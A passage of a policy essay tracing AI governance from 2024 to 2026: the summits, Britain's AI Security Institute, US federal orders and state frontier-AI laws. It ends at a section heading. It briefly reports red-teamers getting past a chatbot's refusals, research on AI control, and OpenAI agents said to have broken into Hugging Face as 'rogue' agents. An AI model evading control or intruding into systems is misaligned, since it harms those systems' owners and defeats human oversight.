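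Critics reply that governments already had venues for discussing development, labour and energy, but had only the summits for frontier risks. The Paris signatories themselves listed the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the African Union as places where AI governance was under discussion. Only the summits had brought heads of government together with the main developers, and with China, to talk about dangerous models. The critics therefore consider the loss of the only forum on catastrophic risk far greater than the gain from an eighth forum on inclusive growth.

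Broad support also means less when the text is weak. The number of signatories rose from 29 to 60 to 89 as the content on frontier models fell to nothing, and the endorsers at Delhi mostly "took note" of voluntary initiatives. Governments at war with each other could sign because the declaration required nothing of them. Broad participation might still be useful later if it gets countries into the habit of meeting, but the 89 endorsements do not show agreement about what to do.

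Judging by the frameworks, I think the critics' strongest argument is about deadlines. The Seoul commitments had some force because everyone knew there would be another summit in nine months and that companies would have to present something there. Once the next host stopped asking, the pressure disappeared. Specialists can keep writing reports without leaders, but they can't make a company such as Samsung publish a safety framework.

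A focus on present harms is a good defence of the Paris text but not of the Delhi one. The Paris signatories wrote about market concentration, consumer protection, gender equality, disinformation and the strain on energy supplies. The Delhi text contains nothing on fraud, fake images, discrimination, privacy or children, and the only drawback it acknowledges is the demand on energy and natural resources. A broader agenda would have added present harms to the frontier ones, but by 2026 the summit declarations had dropped both.

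### Why the summits changed

Three explanations compete with the idea that the new frame itself pushed frontier risks aside, and the dates help to separate them.

France dropped "Safety" from the summit's title before the American election, so the most popular explanation, the change of government in the United States, does not explain the new title. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. But the Seoul leaders had already referred to the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president and his government was signing statements about severe risks. Seoul's hosts had dropped "Safety" from their own summit's title even earlier.

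The release of DeepSeek's R1 also only partly explains the emphasis on opportunity at the Paris summit. The Chinese company released the cheap, openly available reasoning model in January 2025, three weeks before the summit, and American technology shares fell sharply. The news surely made opportunity a more attractive theme, because it suggested that a country outside the United States could build a competitive model without a giant budget. Bengio mentioned R1 in the first full safety report as a sign that powerful systems were getting cheaper, which could equally have been an argument for more attention to risk. Leaders in Paris instead treated it as a reason to pursue opportunity, which fit the agenda their hosts had built around open models and public benefit well before R1's release.

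The host's industrial aims fit the timing better. France has Mistral, one of Europe's few frontier developers, and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, and just before its summit President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. India's summit produced a headline investment figure of $200 billion. A host trying to attract AI investors has little reason to focus its summit on the technology's possible dangers. On this view, the summits' new titles are only a result of the wish for investment.

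Industrial interests explain a lot, but not Britain's choice. The British government wanted AI investment in 2023 as much as France did in 2025, yet it chose safety, partly because leading that discussion was a way to attract talent and prestige. Industrial interests seem to limit what a host will do while leaving some choice of subject. The American position matters more for what happened after Paris. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which used the word "risk" once, and endorsed the Delhi statement, which didn't use it. The word probably wasn't the obstacle, since the Paris statement said so little about safety. Its emphasis on sustainability, inclusion and global governance is a more likely reason. The ten uses of "voluntary" at Delhi and the repeated respect for national sovereignty therefore look like concessions made to win American support, though only the negotiators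 could confirm this.

Britain's signature at Delhi is harder to explain. Its officials had objected that the Paris statement included too little on national security, yet a year later Britain endorsed a text with a few lines on the security of AI systems and nothing on threats to nations. Britain may have cared less about that objection than about staying close to Washington, or its government, which had renamed its AI institute a year earlier, may no longer have looked to summits for work on frontier risks.

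## Britain: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The British government changed its language about AI in early 2025. On 13 January it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, on 11 February it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and on 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The summits leave little behind except texts, but the institute publishes its staff's findings, so anyone can compare its work before and after the name change.

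### From opportunity to security in a month

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the Action Plan, and the government agreed to take forward all fifty of his recommendations. Most were meant to promote growth, for example by expanding public computing power, creating zones where data centres would get planning permission quickly, and using AI more widely in public services. Clifford had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister. In the plan, he also recommended that the new Labour government keep funding the AI Safety Institute, the country's main safety body, and expand its research.

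In his introduction to the plan, Kyle treated safety as a past success. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), quotes his hope that Britain would lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". This comes close to saying that the problem is solved, as insiders often do. He can't have meant that literally, because his party had promised a law on frontier models and had not yet written one.

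The February announcement framed AI risk as a matter of security. Kyle made it around the time of the Munich Security Conference and named weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime as the dangers. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work would otherwise stay the same.

Loss of control fits awkwardly into a security frame, because ministers who talk about security usually have an enemy in mind, and a model could escape its developer's control without one. The new name could easily have led the government to drop the subject, but Kyle included it in a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute. He cited Bengio's safety report for the possibility that risks would come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and added that nobody yet knew their full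 extent.

### Why ministers wanted the new name

Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on the most serious risks. He also linked it to growth, arguing that people and firms will adopt AI more readily if they trust the state to deal with those who misuse it. The change had some justification, since by 2025 people were using "AI safety" for everything from biased hiring software to human extinction, and a body with at most a few hundred staff could not cover all of it. A minister would also find it easier to defend a budget for security than for safety.

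Critics thought the government was retreating from AI safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, lists the rename among many signs of this, alongside a G7 statement on AI that omits the word "safety". He grants that the new name might be cosmetic. But he objects to the exclusion of bias, because the government had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation.

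Kraus thinks the Trump administration's influence was the main cause of the wider shift. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". Three days before the rename, Vice-President Vance spoke in Paris against ideological bias in AI. The two subjects Kyle ruled out were therefore the ones Washington most disliked, which is the best evidence for the critics' reading.

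The evidence that Britain renamed the institute to please the Americans is not conclusive, because British officials had their own reasons. They had complained in Paris that the summit statement did too little on national security, and the institute had spent much of its effort on dangerous capabilities from the beginning. A minister could have wanted the change on its merits and also noticed that the Americans would like it. The change did not secure lasting goodwill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays reports in *The Telegraph* that the White House had stopped British officials from testing advanced American models, and reversed the decision only in October 2026.

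### What the renamed institute works on

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, published in 2023, sorted the risks into misuse, societal harms and loss of control. Misuse covered disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Societal harms included chatbots that encouraged harmful actions, promoted "skewed or radical views" or gave biased advice, and fake content that could weaken public trust in information. The document presented loss of control more cautiously, as a concern of "some experts".

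Two years later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) listed cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the areas it had tested. The institute presented this as two years of continuous testing, and the rename came roughly in the middle. Apart from bias, most of the 2023 list remains in some form. "Autonomous behaviour" is the testers' term for much of what the founding document called loss of control. They had begun to report findings on it, and the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, highlighted the finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

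Loss of control is probably the risk that gained the most attention after the institute was renamed. In July 2025, five months after the change, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. This research is as far removed from policing and defence as any of the institute's work.

The institute continued its work on weapons and hacking, as its new name suggests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes how four of the institute's experts got past a chatbot's refusals in May 2026 to see whether it would give instructions for making anthrax. In April, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security,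 minister says* (2026), Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said the evaluation had made many other countries keen to learn from the institute.

Funding and staffing also point to continuity. The institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million in the last spending review, for purposes that include testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The published total does not show the institute's share, so it is poor evidence that safety research grew, though the government was clearly still funding it. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, joined from OpenAI before the rename. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors in 2026, had advised Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit.

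### Where bias went

British policymakers worried about bias before they worried about frontier risks. Ritchie and colleagues report that a House of Commons committee raised it in 2016. In 2018 the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and a House of Lords committee dismissed superintelligent machines as a distraction from "far more mundane, yet still pressing" matters. Regulatory discussion stayed mostly on fairness, privacy and transparency until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Within months, frontier risks moved to the top of the government's agenda. The Centre lost "Ethics" from its name in early 2024, a year before Kyle's announcement. The 2025 rename therefore completed a shift that began under the safety frame, when a summit and an institute for catastrophic risks left discrimination in a minor role.

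Kyle's exclusion of bias still left a gap in oversight. Britain governs AI mostly through existing regulators, so people treated unfairly by an automated system can complain under equality or data protection law. But those regulators handle particular uses, and they see problems after a company or council has started using the system. The institute was the only British public body that regularly tested frontier models before release. If it does not look for bias in a general-purpose model, thousands of organisations may build on that model before any regulator sees a case.

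Parliament continued to raise the subject, without much success. In the autumn of 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that AI systems were deepening discrimination, and asked for protections for equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The government had still not replied by 17 November, three days after the deadline, though ministers did address cyberattacks and loss of control that month. The institute's programme still included some societal harms. Its work on human influence covers how chatbots persuade people and how users come to depend on them, which includes part of what the founding document said about skewed views. Attention to public danger survived the reframing better than attention to unfairness did, probably because a minister can more easily describe manipulation as a threat to the country than a biased shortlist.

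### The law that Labour promised

Ministers had founded the institute partly to prepare for regulation. The UK government wrote in 2023 that understanding the risks was the "first step" and would inform the rules that followed. Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and admits that the case for it then relied on hypothetical future capabilities.

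The delay to AI legislation began before the opportunity plan. Labour took office in July 2024, and its first legislative programme that month stated an intention to legislate on AI but included no bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had put the bill off to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that it would not come for at least another year. Judging by the order of events, the opportunity frame did not cause the original hesitation. It may have made the later delays easier to defend, since ministers promising to build data centres faster had a reason not to impose new duties on the companies that would use them.

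Keir Starmer left office as prime minister in July 2026, and his successor, Andy Burnham, inherited the promise. Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Labour conference that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan argued Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and British copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

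John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, called this an overstatement. Copyright holders enforce their rights mainly by suing, so a developer who copies without a licence risks a claim for damages, which is different from a ban. The argument also leaves out the danger from the American and Chinese models that Britons use every day. Copyright law that applies only to training in Britain does not restrict them. Getty Images, for example, dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

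In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, set out what the missing law would need to contain. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, make companies report incidents or stop a release. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable and at what threshold, work that ministers began at Seoul and then let lapse. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

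The committee argued for these powers partly by appealing to economic opportunity. It reasoned that people will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that adoption could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy. European Commission officials had made a similar case for their biotechnology law, but they could also point to the single market's need for common rules. The British committee can't point to a comparable need, because most of the developers it wants to regulate are in the United States and China.

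### Safety returns to the prime minister's speeches

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He read out passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors had sent him the day before. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that the institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a blunter line, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

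Burnham's plan depends on the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check what developers do; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

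He also kept the opportunity frame, with the usual references to health care, jobs and growth, and the word "Security" in the institute's name. But the prime minister himself was now addressing loss of control, which specialists had handled for nearly two years. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript posted by the MP who chairs the business committee, Burnham credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it a "global asset".

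Several things pushed the subject up the agenda. AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. A cyberattack had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and Burnham said AI had probably helped the attackers. Reports of AI-assisted attacks in November outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. Burnham also said some people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene. He had promised in September, two months before the institute's letter, to put AI at the centre of the G20 year, so the letter did not start the process. But it gave him a government assessment to quote, which he could not have had if the 2025 reframing had closed the institute or confined it to crime.

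A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out the law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that compulsory independent testing under British law alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, notes that this followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) had already reported that Britain would seek an international agreement first and a domestic law afterwards.

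Reynolds has a point about Britain's size. A company would lose less by withholding its newest model from Britain than from the EU, and British firms and the institute would both lose access. But the same fear would rule out almost any domestic law, including the one his party promised. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's own legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham's office did not mention the clause in its November summary of the bill, which covers essential services, data centres and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have gained powers over frontier developers through a cyber security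 law while refusing to write an AI safety law.

The refusal has continued through a change of prime minister, two changes of technology secretary and a return to the language of safety. That does not show that the opportunity frame caused it, because each of these ministers also depended on American models and had no way to reduce that dependence. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

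## The United States in 2025: an opportunity agenda in Washington, safety laws in the states

British ministers hesitate to regulate frontier developers partly because most of them are American, and in 2025 the US government stopped requiring much of these companies. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But by the end of the year the governors of California and New York had signed laws on the risks of frontier AI, and Trump had signed an order meant to discourage such laws.

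### Vance's speech in Paris

According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance recalled that AI safety "was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

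Word counts are misleading here too. Vance used "safety" five times and "opportunity" three times. He used "risk" in some form three times, but never for a danger that AI poses, and he presented regulators as the threat instead. He called conferences like this one "too risk averse", complained that small firms were "risking massive fines" under European privacy law, and worried that regulation would deter innovators from "taking the risks necessary".

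Vance also said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already dominated the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules benefit. This is partly right, since compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. But a company's motive for wanting rules is not evidence about whether the hazard is real, and legislators can exempt small firms, as the states later did.

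He also described AI as part of the physical economy, dependent on power plants and chip factories, and insisted that it would never replace human beings. This view of AI creates plenty of work for energy, trade and labour officials but almost none for the people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

The dangers he did name came from foreign governments. Authoritarian regimes, he said, had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and the administration would protect American chips and models from them. His warning about cheap, subsidised 5G equipment almost certainly referred to China, which he did not name. He did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. He closed by comparing AI to the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, which is dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers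 misuse but not a model that escapes its owner's control, because a sabre does not act on its own.

Vance added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He did not deny the risks but gave them lower priority. His remark is an unusually clear political statement of Simon's point about scarce attention.

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported a widening three-way rift over AI's future. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gave him too much credit for resetting the international conversation, because France had chosen its theme long before and Washington had changed its policy three weeks earlier.

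### What Biden's order had required

Biden signed his order two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) begins with AI's potential "for both promise and peril" and sets out eight principles on subjects including security, innovation, workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Most of the order instructed federal agencies. The main exception was a duty that Biden imposed on developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

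Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The administration defined the models it was worried about by the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, which are almost exactly the frontier risks.

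The government's attention to these risks had taken the form of rules, but limited ones, which entitled it to see the results but gave it no power to stop a release. The duty also rested on an executive order, so another president could remove it the same way. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service) records that Trump did so through a general order cancelling many of Biden's policies. On 23 January he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. It told officials to review everything their agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim.

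Vance's speech cannot have caused the rule's removal, which came first. But the opportunity frame is older than the speech. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform came about six months before the rules changed, but a party hostile to regulation, with new backers in the technology industry, may simply have been announcing what it already meant to do.

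### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would remain secure. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation.

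Lutnick's instructions broke with the past less than his rhetoric did. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hostile foreign influence in rivals' systems. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, lists six tasks for CAISI: to be the industry's main contact in government, evaluate models for security risks, lead comparisons of American and adversary systems, coordinate testing with other agencies, sign voluntary agreements with companies, and help write guidelines and international standards.

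An official concerned with "demonstrable" risks could leave out loss of control without denying that it might happen, because much of the evidence for it in 2025 was indirect, whereas a tester can measure how well a model finds software flaws. Kyle had kept loss of control in view when he renamed the British institute, but Lutnick did not include it in his list of examples.

The American institute was also easier to change because it had no statute. A House committee had approved a bill in 2024 to give a similar centre a basis in law, but Congress had not enacted it, so a cabinet secretary could restructure the institute by himself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, survived the Reagan years partly because it had a statute.

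### Inside the Action Plan

The White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Most of the recommendations in *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) fit the strategy's title, including faster permits for data centres, more electricity, more exports and fewer regulations. The strategy drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the committee's briefing.

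The last two headings of the third part are about frontier risks. Under the first, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also check foreign systems for back doors, and agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. Earlier in the plan, officials admit that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and ask the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does) and AI control (keeping AI systems under human control, according to the committee's briefing). Other recommendations would add AI to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents and set up a centre for sharing warnings.

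Loss of control, missing from Lutnick's list in June, returned in July as a research subject. The plan's reason for this research was military, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Its reason for testing American models was partly foreign rivals. Because the United States leads, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Testers would run much the same tests if the reason were safety itself. But the plan contains no argument for holding back an American model if a test finds a danger that has nothing to do with an enemy.

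The plan's firmest safety rule would require every institution with federal research funding to order custom-made genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, since a malicious customer could order parts of a pathogen. The requirement would be enforced instead of relying on voluntary promises. Biden's order had started work on the same screening. The rule would apply to biologists and their suppliers, while the plan asked frontier developers, whose models might help the malicious customer, only to cooperate.

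What the plan dropped is clearest beside Biden's order.

| Concern | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Developers must report test results | Voluntary testing with CAISI; compulsory DNA screening for federally funded laboratories |
| Loss of control | Developers must report tests for self-copying | Research on control and interpretability |
| Discrimination | A guiding principle | No measures |
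| Misinformation | Named among the main social harms | NIST to delete references from its guidance |
| Privacy | A guiding principle | Passing mentions |
| Consumer protection | Enforce existing law and add safeguards | Review past cases that may burden AI |
| Workers | Bargaining rights and limits on surveillance | Training and studies of the labour market |

The NIST guidance is a voluntary framework that organisations use to manage AI risks. Officials were also to remove its references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, is responsible for the consumer cases.

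Both administrations were concerned about bias in AI, but they meant different things by it. Biden's officials worried that AI would treat people unfairly in hiring, housing and health care, while Trump's officials worried that developers were building left-wing opinions into their models. Trump's officials proposed that the government buy language models only from companies whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". The agency that tested models for weapons risks would also examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

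The result looks a lot like American biotechnology policy after 1986. In both cases, officials who wanted an industry to grow kept paying attention to physical dangers that could embarrass them and dropped questions about fairness and power. Frontier AI risks, at least those involving an adversary, kept more of Washington's attention than other AI risks, but developers lost their federal legal duty related to them.

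### Three state laws

California began working on such a duty before Trump's election. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and made them legally responsible for failures. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

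This law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of three ways, similar to those on a list the federal government had just deleted: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

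A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, and then follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and it may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 turned the central promise of the Seoul summit into a legal obligation, though only for some of the companies that made that promise. The law covers IBM and Samsung, which missed the Seoul deadline, only if they train a model above the threshold.

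In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) notes that developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and that a first violation can bring a $1 million fine.

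Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also due to take effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits address a weakness of the other two laws, which leave regulators to rely largely on what companies publish about themselves.

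All three laws are modest. Companies still write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. None of the laws gives anyone a general power to block a release. But they have deadlines, penalties and officials to enforce them, which is more than any summit produced.

Vance had warned that incumbents ask for safety regulation, and Anthropic, a leading company, did endorse SB 53 before it passed. But the law spares start-ups its heaviest duties. If it favoured Anthropic, it did so over other large companies that had not yet written a framework, and it is hard to see how that would eliminate "the startups and the grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect.

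### Washington tries to close the route

Opponents of state AI regulation first tried to block it through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had objected to it, as had senators worried about its effects on children and musicians, and frontier risks were a minor part of the debate.

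The Action Plan, published three weeks later, cautiously proposed limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome AI rules, but accepted that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". An attempt to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill failed in early December. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December.

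His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its law. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress.

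The only state law Trump named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Two provisions nevertheless seem to cover SB 53 and similar laws. Under one, the Commerce Department was to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution's protection of free speech. The other was the disclosure standard. The draft bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but it had no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

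An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. *Executive Order 14365*, a briefing by the law firm Taft, notes that this order overturned no state laws. Instead, the order put pressure on states by threatening lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, and SB 53 came into force on 1 January. The order may have discouraged bills in poorer states that depend more on federal grants, but this would be hard to detect because nobody counts the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

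### Venue shopping, by both sides

Some of this fits the theory of venue shopping well. Supporters of frontier safety had lost the support of the executive branch and never had that of Congress, but they won in the states, where different people decide. One state then copied another, as one would expect from positive feedback, and three large states acted within ten months.

California's push for a safety law predates the opportunity agenda in Washington. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Biden's order was in force and the federal institute was just starting work. He was responding to the lack of any law on frontier models from Congress, under either party, and to the number of developers based near him. California would probably have ended up with something like SB 53 whoever had won the presidency. The federal reversal made the law matter more, because it no longer duplicated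 a federal duty. It also let Hochul argue that New York and California were setting a joint standard while Washington lagged behind.

The states also did not need a new image of AI to act. Newsom presented SB 53 as proof that California could protect people and keep its industry thriving, and the law also provides for planning a public computing cluster for researchers. The opportunity frame was nearly as strong in Sacramento as in Washington, but California had a bill ready and the votes to pass it, and its governor had already turned down a tougher one.

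The White House and its allies also looked for a venue that could take AI regulation away from the states. They tried the House, the Senate, the defence bill, and then the courts and two regulatory commissions. Universities that wanted Congress to override Cambridge's rules on genetic engineering had used the same strategy in 1977.

Such efforts can have an unintended effect, because calling for one national rule raises the question of what it should contain. When the European Commission faced that question over biotechnology, it ended up with a stricter law than it had first wanted. Something similar has begun in Congress. The ten-year ban of 2025 offered almost nothing in return for blocking state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes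 into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September 2026, companies would have had to accept more federal regulation in exchange for a law overriding the states'. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would still override state laws, but would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model, a power that neither Biden's order nor any of the three state laws contains. Incidents during 2026 had a good deal to do with the change, but the state laws gave companies a reason to want a federal bill at all. Still, at the end of September,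 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly toothless one about electricity bills.

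## The United States in 2026: incidents bring frontier risks back to the White House

At the end of September 2026 Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law, so the federal response to that year's events came from the president. In 2025 Donald Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI rules, and Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about opportunity. In 2026 Trump invited developers to let the government examine new models before release, got six companies to sign a safety agreement, and set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence.

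| 2026 | Event | Words | Institutions | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | A developer warns about its own model | Federal testing centre hires and fires a director within days | No change |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | "Innovation and Security" | National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models need review | Cyber duties for federal agencies; voluntary review for developers |
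| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | "Rogue" agents become a news story | No change | No new federal duty |
| August | Officials finish the testing framework | Text unpublished | Members of Congress ask why the testing centre has stopped publishing | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Order on "Super Intelligence", and a safety accord | Agencies drop the term "AI" | Companies promise auditors and board committees | "Morally binding" only |
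| October | Super Intelligence Force | Officials demand incident reports | New task force | Industry may write its own standards |
| November | AP reports on the testing centre | No change | Staff asked to report informally to the White House | No change |

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

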